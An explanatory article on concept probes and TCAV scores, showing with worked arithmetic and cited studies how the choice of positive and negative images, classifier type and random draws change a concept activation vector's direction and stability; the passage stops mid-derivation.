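# How the choice of concept images and negative images affects concept probes

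## How does a set of images become a concept vector?

A concept probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to detect a concept, such as stripes or the colour red. Probes are a tool for interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each category. Nobody writes the steps in between by hand, and the thousands of numbers that make up those steps have no labels. A probe links a pattern in those numbers to a word that people understand.

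To build a probe for "striped", a researcher collects images that show stripes (the positive set) and images to contrast with them (the negative set). Together, these form the probe dataset. The probe learns whatever distinguishes the two sets, so if the striped images are also close-ups and the others are not, the probe labeled "striped" may have learned to detect close-ups.

The standard procedure, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). In one of the paper's main examples, TCAV measures how much stripes matter to a network when it classifies a picture as a zebra. The two networks in the paper, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, sort photographs into categories that include zebra but not striped, so the analyst has to supply the concept of stripes.

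### From photographs to a direction

The method starts with a set of striped pictures, which can be small. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for Captum, a software library that implements the method, uses 120. Kim and colleagues sometimes used fewer. To study the class "dumbbell", they took 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine, and "arms" came out as more important to the class than the other concepts they tried.

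For the negative set, the tutorial uses 120 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Images chosen this way, without checking whether they contain the concept, are called random negatives.

The analyst then runs both sets through the network, without changing it, and stops at one layer. A layer is a stage of the computation that takes the numbers the previous stage produced and computes new ones, called activations. In an image network, the activations usually form a grid with several channels at each position, and the analyst flattens this grid into a single list. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels gives a list of 100,352 numbers. Each photograph $x$ thus becomes a point $f_l(x)$ in a space with as many dimensions as layer $l$ has activations.

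Next comes the probe, a linear classifier. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and assigns the image to the striped side if the total is above zero:

$$f_l(x)\cdot v + b > 0$$

Training finds weights $v$ and a constant $b$ that separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary between the two sides. The weights $v$ also define a direction in the space, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped side. Scaled to length one, this direction is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped" at that layer. Some researchers skip the classifier and subtract the average activations of the negatives from those of the positives. The resulting direction also counts as a CAV.

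A probe's accuracy on its training images is weak evidence that it has learned the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, another standard image network, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. All 148 probes classified all their training images correctly. The activation space has far more dimensions than there are images, so a boundary separating the two sets nearly always exists, even when the labels are nonsensical. Kim and colleagues noted that their own method will produce a CAV even from a randomly chosen set of images.

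The analyst therefore holds out some positives and negatives from training and measures the share of them that the finished probe classifies correctly, called the probe accuracy. Kim and colleagues used a held-out set one third the size of the training set. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested each probe on 200 new images. Their probes had classified the training images perfectly but averaged 81% accuracy on the new ones, where guessing would have given 50%.

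### From a direction to a score

The steps so far don't involve zebras. The analyst next asks how the network's "zebra" output would change if an image's activations moved slightly along the CAV.

That output is a logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Write $h_{l,k}$ for the part of the network that leads from layer $l$ to the logit of class $k$. Its gradient, $\nabla h_{l,k}$, is a list of rates, one for each activation in the layer, giving how fast the logit rises or falls as that activation increases. Kim and colleagues combine the gradient with the CAV $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ in a directional derivative:

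$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

The middle expression is the change in the logit after a tiny step $\epsilon$ along the CAV, divided by the size of the step. The right-hand side gives the same number by multiplying the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adding up the products. Kim and colleagues call this number the conceptual sensitivity. If it is positive, a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for this photograph.

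One photograph settles nothing about zebras in general, so the analyst repeats the calculation for a whole set $X_k$ of zebra images. The TCAV score is the share with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{\text{number of images in }X_k\text{ with positive sensitivity}}{\text{number of images in }X_k}$$

Suppose ten zebra photographs have these (invented) sensitivities: 1.4, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 and −1.8. Eight are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs, so it doesn't mean that stripes make up 80% of what the network takes for a zebra. If all eight positive values shrank to 0.01, the score would still be 0.8, although the average sensitivity would now be negative. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes size into account, and the Captum library reports one alongside the share of positive sensitivities.

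The Captum tutorial tests the concept "striped" on 50 zebra photographs at three layers of GoogLeNet. The score is 0.98 or 1.0 every time, meaning that a step towards stripes raises the zebra output for 49 or all 50 photographs. (The tutorial uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points instead of taking it at one.) It also reports scores of 0.02 or 0 for the random photographs, but these add no information. The two sets have one boundary between them, so the vector for the random photographs is the striped vector reversed, and its score is one minus the striped score.

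Any set of images yields some CAV, so in the original method Kim and colleagues refit the probe, typically 500 times, against different random images and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They also train relative CAVs, which replace the random negatives with images of rival concepts, such as dots and meshes.

### Readable from the layer, or used by the network

The procedure yields two numbers that people often confuse. Probe accuracy is evidence about whether the concept can be read from the layer, while the TCAV score is evidence about whether the network uses the concept for a particular class.

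Kim and colleagues compared layers by the accuracy of their concept probes. Probes for colours were accurate throughout the network, while probes for objects and people improved in the later layers. This fits the older finding that early layers respond to simple features and later layers combine them. Probe accuracy does not take the network's class outputs into account, so a "striped" probe can be accurate even if the network's zebra logit does not depend on stripes.

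Such cases occur, at least in networks that process text. Using a synthetic task, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a probe could recover a property well above chance even when the property was distributed as random noise and could not have helped with the task. The network had encoded it incidentally. Accordingly, Barez, Wu and colleagues' broad survey of interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), accepts "P is encoded" as a conclusion from probing but rejects "the model uses P".

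Probe accuracy and the TCAV score measure different things, which explains mixed results. If the probe is accurate but the TCAV score is near 0.5, the layer carries information about stripes that does not consistently raise or lower the zebra output. A high TCAV score with an inaccurate probe is worse, because the network is sensitive to a direction that the analyst has little reason to call "striped".

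Kim and colleagues tested whether the TCAV score reflects what a network uses. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each, such as the word "cab" at the bottom of a picture of a cab. They trained four networks on versions of this dataset that differed in how often the caption was wrong, then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. For cabs, accuracy without captions was high, and so was the TCAV score for the image concept. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. This is decent evidence that the score reflects what the network uses, though the results they present cover only two classes. The researchers also made the caption images unusually clean by shuffling all the pixels outside the caption, a degree of control that an analyst with a folder of striped pictures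 doesn't have.

Gradients also call for caution because they describe very small steps, and Barez and colleagues point out that gradient-based maps of an image can highlight features that the model is insensitive to. Before anyone claims that a model uses a concept, they want a causal test that alters the activations themselves and checks whether the output changes. A TCAV score is better evidence of use than probe accuracy, but weaker evidence than such a test.

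### Where the images come from

Many concept images come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labelled" dataset that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled for *Network Dissection*. Their original aim was to find out which concepts individual units of a network respond to. This required labels for everything from colours to whole scenes, and no single collection had them all, so they merged several. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) puts the merged dataset at 63,305 images.

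| Kind of concept | Labels | Source | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part of an object | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | Computed for every pixel | 59,250 |

The third column matters most for probes. The kind of concept largely determines which collection the images come from, and every texture, including "striped", comes from the Describable Textures Dataset. Textures are a small part of Broden; *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) counts 5,640 texture images among the 57,095 in a reworked edition.

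For *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) began with about 100,000 pictures that Google and Flickr returned for texture words. Crowd workers removed images that were blurry or watermarked, or in which the texture didn't fill almost the whole frame. Three annotators then voted on each remaining image, and the researchers chose 120 per word by hand from a shortlist of about 200. A typical "striped" image is therefore a pattern from edge to edge, with little or no scene around it.

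Random negatives usually come from ImageNet. The version that Bau and colleagues describe has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and centres on objects. The remaining source is an ordinary image search, which can supply pictures of any concept an analyst can name, but without the checking that Cimpoi and colleagues did.

### Three forms of contamination

A probe dataset is contaminated if either set contains a mislabelled image or if the sets differ systematically in something other than the concept. The network is already trained when the analyst fits the probe, so contamination changes what the vector represents, not the network. In work on language models, where the term is better known, contamination means that test questions have ended up in a model's training data. This inflates test scores because the model has seen the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), for example,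 found that one public model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval together with their reference solutions.

The negative images can contain the concept. Suppose the concept is stripes and the negatives are 120 random ImageNet photographs. Zebra is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so if all classes are equally likely, the chance of drawing at least one zebra is about 11%. Photographs of tigers, deckchairs and pinstriped suits can also contain stripes. The Captum tutorial says the random images should be distinct from the concept images and the zebra images, but its code loads whatever the folder contains. Labels don't reliably prevent the problem. Broden has texture labels only for its texture images, so a photograph of a living room with a striped sofa has no "striped" label. An analyst who assumes that images without this label have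 no stripes will treat that photograph as a negative.

Positive images can also lack the concept. A search for "striped shirt" may return a plain shirt from a shop page that mentions stripes elsewhere. Cimpoi and colleagues kept roughly one in eighteen of the images they downloaded. Many of the rest were of poor quality or surplus to the 120 they wanted per word, rather than wrong. But they probably wouldn't have needed the votes and the inspection by hand if search results were reliable.

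Even when every label is correct, the two sets can differ by a confound, which is a feature other than the concept that is more common in one set than in the other. For example, the concept images might be striped textures that fill the whole frame, while the negative images are ImageNet photographs of objects. The probe can separate these sets by stripes, by whether the picture shows an object in front of a background, or by some mixture of the two, and nothing in its training favours the stripes.

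*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes the same problem with text. There, a probe is used to find out whether a language model saw certain texts in training, and Braun objects that the probe will use anything that separates its two sets. In several widely used collections, a classifier with no access to the model could tell "seen" texts from "unseen" ones, because the compilers had split them by publication date and the two groups therefore differed in topic and style. Checking images one at a time can reveal a zebra among the negatives or a plain shirt among the positives, but it can't reveal a confound, because a confound is a difference between the two sets as a whole.

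## Why do the negative images help decide what the vector means?

A CAV describes a difference between two sets of images, so changing the negatives can change its direction even if the positives stay the same. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the simplest kind of CAV, which is the average activation of the positives minus that of the negatives.

### Subtracting the averages

Suppose a layer adds one fixed list of numbers to its activations whenever an image shows stripes, another whenever it shows an outdoor scene, and so on for every feature. The activations of image $x$ are then

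$$f_l(x)=a+\sum_j z_j(x)\,u_j+\text{noise}$$

Here $a$ is the part that all images share, $z_j(x)$ is 1 if image $x$ has feature $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $u_j$ is the direction, or list of numbers, for feature $j$.

In the average over the positives, each direction $u_j$ appears in proportion to $p_j^+$, the share of positives with that feature. In the average over the negatives, it appears in proportion to $p_j^-$. Subtracting one average from the other removes $a$, and with enough images the noise nearly cancels:

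$$v\approx\sum_j \left(p_j^+-p_j^-\right)u_j$$

Each feature's weight in the CAV is therefore its frequency among the positives minus its frequency among the negatives. A feature that is equally common in both sets gets a weight of zero, however conspicuous it is, and one that is more common among the negatives gets a negative weight. If the positives for a "striped" CAV are frame-filling textures and the negatives are object photographs, the CAV will also point away from "object in the middle of the picture".

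This illustration assumes that features simply add up, that each one adds the same amount in every image, and that nothing else differs between the two sets. The angles calculated below also assume that the directions are perpendicular and equally long. Real layers need not meet any of these conditions.

*Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) treats the CAV as a random quantity that depends on which images the researcher draws. When the CAV is computed as a difference of averages, its expected value is the mean activation for the concept images minus the mean activation for the negative images. The negatives therefore supply one of the two terms, regardless of how the network represents the images. Schnoor and colleagues call the distribution of negative images "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked its influence.

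Researchers can also use this cancellation to find the direction of a shortcut, such as a stray mark that a network has come to rely on, by comparing images of one class with and without the mark. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), this works if both groups represent the class well enough, because one can then assume that the features that really define the class stay out of the CAV.

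### Stripes and outdoor scenes

In an invented probe dataset for "striped", all the positives show stripes and 90% are outdoor scenes. Of the random negatives, 10% show stripes and 30% are outdoor scenes. Stripes then have a weight of 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 in the CAV, and outdoor scenes have a weight of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between this CAV and the pure stripes direction it is

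$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2+0.6^2}}\approx 0.83$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees.

Probe accuracy is a poor way to detect this problem. A probe that responded only to outdoor scenes would classify 90% of the positives and 70% of the negatives correctly, an average of 80%, compared with 95% for a probe that responded only to stripes. An analyst who sees 80% has little reason to suspect that the probe ignores stripes.

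The tilt also affects the TCAV score. If a network's zebra logit rises with outdoor scenes but does not depend on stripes, a step along the CAV still raises the logit for every zebra photograph, because the step is partly towards "outdoor". The TCAV score for "striped" is then 1.0. The score can also be too low. If a unit step towards stripes raises some logit by 1 and a unit step towards outdoor scenes lowers it by 2, the effect along the CAV has the same sign as 0.9 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.3, so the TCAV score is 0 even though stripes raise the logit.

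If we keep the same positives but choose new negatives, 90% of them outdoor scenes and 10% striped as before, the outdoor weight falls to zero and the CAV points straight at stripes. The outdoor-only probe still gets 90% of the positives right but only 10% of the negatives, so its accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing. This is the reasoning behind using matched negatives to remedy confounds.

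A larger set of random negatives would not have the same effect, because it would make the estimate more precise without correcting its direction. Schnoor and colleagues show that the random variation in this kind of CAV shrinks as the sets grow, but the CAV's expected value does not change. In the example, increasing each set from 120 to 12,000 images reduces the standard deviation of the outdoor weight from 0.05 to 0.005, while its mean remains 0.6.

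Negatives that don't contain the concept can still leave other features in the vector. In one experiment, Schnoor and colleagues contrasted the concept "blue" with images of random noise. In the stripes example, noise negatives would contain no stripes, which would raise the stripes weight to 1.0. But they would also contain no outdoor scenes, so the outdoor weight would rise to 0.9 and the cosine would fall to 0.74. The outdoor-only probe would score 95%. The result would probably be worse in a real network, because features shared by all photographs cancel only when the negatives are photographs too.

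### When the negatives contain the concept

Striped images among the negatives reduce the vector's weight on stripes. They don't change its weight on outdoor scenes if they show outdoor scenes as often as the other negatives do. The table compares several negative sets for the same positives.

| Negative set | Show stripes | Outdoor scenes | Stripes weight | Outdoor weight | Cosine with stripes | Accuracy of outdoor-only probe |
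|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, stripes removed | 0% | 30% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 80% |
| Random | 10% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 80% |
| Random, many stripes | 40% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 80% |
| Random, mostly stripes | 70% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 80% |
| Matched for outdoor scenes | 10% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Noise | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 95% |

Once 40% of the negatives show stripes, the CAV points as much towards outdoor scenes as towards stripes. Above 40%, it points mainly towards outdoor scenes, though it is still labelled "striped". Positives without stripes have the same effect, because they also reduce the difference between how often stripes appear in the positives and in the negatives.

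Including concept images among the negatives is harmful mostly because it lets a confound take up a larger share of the vector. Without a confound, this mistake would do much less harm. The CAV would get shorter, but analysts rescale it to length one anyway, and its direction would still represent stripes. The main problem would be that noise makes up more of the vector because the signal is weaker.

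One stray zebra picture among 120 negatives lowers the stripes weight by less than 0.01. Negatives that contain the concept become a serious problem when the concept is common in ordinary photographs, as sky and the colour green are. If the striped negatives are mostly outdoor scenes, they also reduce the confound. Replacing a tenth of the stripe-free negatives with zebras on grassland changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.53 and leaves the cosine at 0.86. These results come from arithmetic, not from an experiment on a real network, where the effects could be larger or smaller.

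### What a trained classifier does differently

Most analysts train a classifier instead of subtracting averages. Logistic regression finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable, while a support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets. Both are meant to separate the sets, so besides the distance between the averages, it matters how much the activations vary around those averages and which activations vary together. A table of numbers called the covariance summarises this variation.

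An older classifier, linear discriminant analysis, shows the role of covariance most plainly. Its weights are

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu^+-\mu^-\right)$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the sets. If the features vary independently, this amounts to dividing each difference in frequency by the feature's variance, so a cue that is nearly always right gets extra weight.

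This can improve the CAV. In the first example, if stripes and outdoor scenes are independent within each set and there is no other noise, the variances are 0.045 for stripes and 0.15 for outdoor scenes. The weights become 20 for stripes and 4 for outdoor scenes, and the CAV's cosine with stripes rises from 0.83 to 0.98.

Linear discriminant analysis can also do much worse than subtracting averages. Suppose the confound is instead "pattern fills the frame", which is true of all the positives and 2% of the negatives. Subtracting averages gives weights of 0.9 for stripes and 0.98 for the confound, so the vector has a cosine of 0.68 with the stripes direction. Linear discriminant analysis gives weights of 20 and 100, and the cosine falls to 0.20. A classifier puts most of its weight on whichever cue separates the two sets most cleanly, and with a badly chosen negative set that cue may not be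 the concept.

A probe on a layer with 100,352 activations has 100,352 weights, but 240 training images give only 240 constraints on them. There are therefore at least 100,112 independent ways to change the weights without changing the probe's output on any training image. The images alone don't determine the vector's direction, which also depends on the training procedure.

When the sets are perfectly separable, as they were for all 148 concepts in the ResNet50 study, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights has no best solution, because scaling the weights up always improves the fit. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that the result depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps using a few images at a time, tends towards the boundary with the widest gap between the sets. Adam, a popular variant that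 adapts the step size for each weight, reaches significantly different solutions, so two analysts with the same images and the same kind of classifier can get different CAVs.

A support vector machine is sensitive to a few individual images because only those nearest the boundary determine where it lies. Martin (2019) demonstrated this in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge master's thesis, using made-up points in two dimensions. Removing one influential point turned the machine's direction considerably but changed the difference of averages much less.

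Martin then compared methods on Inception V3, with "striped" as the concept, zebra as the class and the same ten negative sets for each method. At a middle layer, the average TCAV score was 0.85 with support vector machines (each CAV was the average of 100 of them) and 0.87 with the difference of averages. At a layer near the output, the averages were 0.45 and 0.56, on opposite sides of the neutral value. Individual scores at that layer varied a lot, so this does not prove that the choice of method reverses the conclusion. Still, an analyst who reports a score should also report how they computed the CAV.

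A penalty on large weights makes the methods' vectors more similar. Schnoor and colleagues show this for ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares and penalises the squared weights. As the penalty grows, the covariance matters less, and if the two sets are the same size, the weights approach the direction of the difference of averages. A strong penalty therefore makes the classifier less likely to rely mainly on one very reliable cue, but the confound still gets a weight based on how often it appears in each set.

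### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with brain recordings. They train classifiers to tell, for example, whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand, and they often took a large weight on a sensor to mean that the sensor picks up the relevant activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this interpretation can be wrong.

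In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, which means weights of 1 and −1. The second sensor gets a weight of the same size as the first, although it records none of the signal.

Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter, because they extract the signal from the data. A pattern describes how the signal shows up in the data. In this example, the pattern is 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the second. The filter is the right tool for detecting a concept, while the pattern shows how the activations change when the concept appears.

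In a second example, the two conditions differ on sensor 1, with averages of 1.5 and −1.5, but not on sensor 2. The noise on the two sensors is correlated, so sensor 2 helps cancel the noise on sensor 1. Sensor 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label. Linear discriminant analysis raises this to 0.92 by giving sensor 2 twice the weight of sensor 1. The resulting filter, (1, 2), is 63 degrees away from the pattern, (1, 0).

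To turn a filter into a pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by the covariance of all the data, $\Sigma_x$, and divide by the variance of the filter's output, $\sigma_{\hat s}^2$:

$$\text{pattern}=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\sigma_{\hat s}^2}$$

With the numbers of the second example, the multiplication gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.27&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.67\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

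and the weight on the empty sensor disappears. The conversion has become a working tool in the field. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, uses it because raw weights mix the relevant signal with the cancelling of noise.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction between filters and patterns to concept probes. A trained linear classifier yields a filter, and they propose using a pattern instead, called a Pattern-CAV. With only two labels, concept and no concept, the Pattern-CAV is exactly the difference between the two groups' average activations.

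They first tested both the filter and the Pattern-CAV on artificial two-dimensional data, using a model built to ignore the concept, so the correct TCAV score was 0.5. Sensitivity along the Pattern-CAV stayed at zero for every noise direction, but sensitivity along the filter changed with the noise direction. With the filter, a concept that the model ignored could therefore appear to raise or lower its output.

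Image networks are harder to check, since nobody knows the true direction of a concept in advance. Pahde and colleagues got around this by inserting the concept themselves. They printed timestamps on pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped body parts on computer-generated birds. The true direction for an image is then its activations with the concept minus its activations without it. In the frequency formula, this is a perfect match, because every feature the change doesn't affect is present in both versions and cancels.

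The Pattern-CAV is designed to estimate the concept's direction, and it was closer to the true direction than the filter from a support vector machine at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network, and on all three datasets. The filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is what it was designed to do.

The better direction sometimes helped in practice. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to ignore the timestamp, using the CAV to specify what to ignore. In VGG16, an estimated 62% of the evidence for the output came from the timestamp before retraining, compared with 54% to 60% after retraining with four kinds of filter and 26% after retraining with the Pattern-CAV. On two other networks, the methods were within about three percentage points of one another, so the gain depends on the network. Pahde and colleagues recommend filters for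 tasks where an analyst only needs to know whether an image contains the concept.

A Pattern-CAV does not correct for a badly chosen negative set. It leaves out signals unrelated to the concept label, which Pahde and colleagues call distractors. But an outdoor scene that appears in 90% of the positives and 30% of the negatives is related to the label, so it keeps its weight of 0.6 in the Pattern-CAV, and only different images can remove that weight.

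### Relative CAVs

Choosing different negatives can also make the question more specific. Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular. One possible explanation follows from the frequency formula. Suppose every hair picture shows a face, but only 20% of the random negatives do, and neither hair colour appears among the negatives. Each CAV then has a weight of 1.0 for its own colour and 0.8 for faces. Even if the network's directions for the two colours and for faces are all perpendicular, the CAVs have a cosine of 0.39, entirely because they share the face component.

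A relative CAV removes this overlap. If the negatives for "brown hair" are images of black-haired people, faces are equally common in both sets and cancel out. For "striped", Kim and colleagues used the dotted and meshed images together as the negatives. They used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including those on stripes and zebras and on the signs doctors look for in diabetic eye disease.

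All three textures share the feature "repeating pattern". If 5% of random photographs have it, it gets a weight of 0.95 in an ordinary "striped" CAV and zero in the relative one. Other features the textures share, such as filling the frame or coming from the same collection, also get weight in the ordinary CAV but not in the relative one.

But the vector now also depends on the rivals. With half the negatives dotted and half meshed, the weights are 1.0 for stripes, −0.5 for dots and −0.5 for meshes. A step along this CAV adds stripes and removes dots and meshes. A network that ignored stripes but treated dots as evidence against "zebra" would therefore produce a high TCAV score for "striped". The score supports only the claim that replacing dots and meshes with stripes tends to raise the zebra logit, and it could change if the analyst chose checks and zigzags as the rivals instead.

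## What changes when the random images are drawn again?

An analyst who uses random negatives leaves the choice of rival concepts to chance. A second draw of 120 ImageNet photographs contains different animals, rooms and landscapes, so the probe finds a slightly different boundary, and both the CAV and the TCAV score change. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

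### The original significance test

Kim and colleagues built their test on this variation. The positives stay the same in all of the 500 or so runs, and a meaningful concept, they argue, should give TCAV scores that behave consistently. A two-sided t-test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the neutral value. With $R$ runs, an average score $\bar T$ and a standard deviation $d$, the test statistic is

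$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{d/\sqrt{R}}$$

They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They test two hypotheses, so a conventional threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

The test does remove some bad results. At one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

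Passing is still a fairly weak result, because 500 runs make the test very sensitive. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 gives a t of 3.4 and a p-value below 0.001, even though it is barely different from neutral. The average score and its spread are therefore more informative than statistical significance. A correction for two hypotheses is also too lenient for an analyst who tests three concepts at nine layers, since those 27 tests would need a threshold of about 0.002.

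### How much the results vary

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) found early evidence that a CAV's performance can vary widely with the random seed. They adapted VGG16 to 20 ImageNet categories and trained CAVs for parts of animals with 50 different seeds. They then used each CAV to sort test images and measured its recall, the share of the relevant pictures it retrieved. For "tail", where the relevant pictures showed two kinds of cat, recall averaged 52% but ranged from 18% to 86%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. For "fins", where the relevant pictures showed two kinds of shark, it ranged from 1% to 41%.

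These figures measure recall rather than the TCAV score, so they show only that the vector is unstable. They may not be typical of results with photographic negatives, because Soni and colleagues describe their negatives as "random tensors", which suggests arrays of random numbers. The seed may also have affected the training of the classifier.

They mainly addressed this by changing each image slightly to make the network more confident in its existing prediction, which pushes the two sets apart, and by averaging ten classifiers. For "tail", this raised the average recall to 81% and cut the standard deviation to 6.4 points. In their abstract, they credit the smaller spread to a further step that makes the negative activations perpendicular to those of the concept, but in their results, the version with that step has a standard deviation of 12.9 points.

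Martin found that TCAV scores changed little when only the split between training and held-out images changed, but could change dramatically when a new set of random photographs replaced the old one. The table gives the scores for "striped" and zebras on Inception V3, over ten negative sets with ten splits each.

| How the CAV was computed | Negatives per set | Middle layer: average (standard deviation) | Layer near the output: average (standard deviation) |
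|---|---|---|---|
| One support vector machine | 50 | 0.83 (0.054) | 0.48 (0.284) |
| Average of 100 support vector machines | 50 | 0.85 (0.021) | 0.45 (0.166) |
| Difference of averages | 50 | 0.87 (0.012) | 0.56 (0.085) |
| Difference of averages | 500 | 0.87 (0.010) | 0.56 (0.042) |

Part of the variation came from the classifier, because the usual software trains its support vector machine with a randomised procedure. Averaging 100 of these machines removed much of the spread. Using ten times as many negatives also reduced the standard deviation of the score near the output, from 0.085 to 0.042, but hardly changed it at the middle layer. If the variance were inversely proportional to the number of negatives, the standard deviation near the output would have fallen to about 0.027. Some of the remaining variation may come from the positives, since each split trained the probe on a different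 two-thirds of them.

The sample size for the t-test should be the number of separately drawn negative sets, however many probes the analyst trains on each. Each row summarises 100 scores, but these come from only ten negative sets. With a sample size of ten, the averaged support vector machines have a t of about −1.0 near the output, and the difference of averages with 50 negatives has a t of about 2.2. Neither is significant at the 0.025 threshold. Treating the scores as 100 independent runs would give t values of −3.0 and 7.1, which would both count as significant but have opposite signs.

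### More images steady the vector

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how fast a CAV settles down as the negative set grows. They keep the concept images fixed and let the number of random images, $N$, increase without limit. Their main theorem covers logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If $v_N$ is the weight vector from $N$ random images, then

$$\sqrt{N}\,\big(v_N-v_\infty\big)\to\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)$$

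For large $N$, the vector scatters around a limit $v_\infty$ in a bell-shaped distribution whose variance is proportional to $1/N$, so doubling the number of random images halves the variance. Similar results have been proved for support vector machines and for the difference of averages.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The random images surround the concept in activation space, so that a real share of them lies in every direction from the average concept image.
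- The classifier's constant $b_N$ falls fast enough to offset the growing imbalance between the sets, so that $Ne^{b_N}$ settles at a finite number.
- The weights converge to some fixed vector $v_\infty$.
- Extreme activations are rare. Formally, $\|Z\|^2e^{2v\cdot Z}$ has a finite average for every $v$, where $Z$ is the activation of a random image. This holds whenever activations have an upper and a lower limit.

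Wenkmann and Garreau call the convergence of the weights their central assumption. It requires only that the vector converges to some limit, so the theorem also applies when that limit represents the wrong concept.

They tested the result on four kinds of data. For images, they used the Broden concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" with ResNet50 and several other networks. For tables, they used census records, a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the concepts "male" and "female". For text, they used film reviews and groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For images combined with text, they used models such as CLIP, which rates how well a picture matches a caption. For several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, they computed 50 CAVs from different random draws and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

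They report that the variance of the CAV (the sum of the variances of its entries) fell roughly as $1/N$ throughout, but the curves they fitted differ greatly between methods. The next table gives the values of those curves for one layer of ResNet50.

| Method | CAV variance at N = 10 | CAV variance at N = 300 | Standard deviation of TCAV score at N = 10 | Standard deviation of TCAV score at N = 300 |
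|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Difference of averages | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

If the variance followed a pure $1/N$ law, it would fall to a thirtieth. With the difference of averages, it falls to about a twentieth, which is close to that. With the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software, it falls by only a third. Wenkmann and Garreau note that some settings converge slowly. This is unsurprising because the theorem describes what happens when $N$ is very large.

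### Why the score can stay unstable

A steadier vector does not guarantee a steadier TCAV score, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose a zebra photograph has a true sensitivity $\mu$ along the limiting vector. The measured sensitivity is then $\mu$ plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, and if the error follows a bell curve, the chance of a positive sign is

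$$P(\text{positive})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

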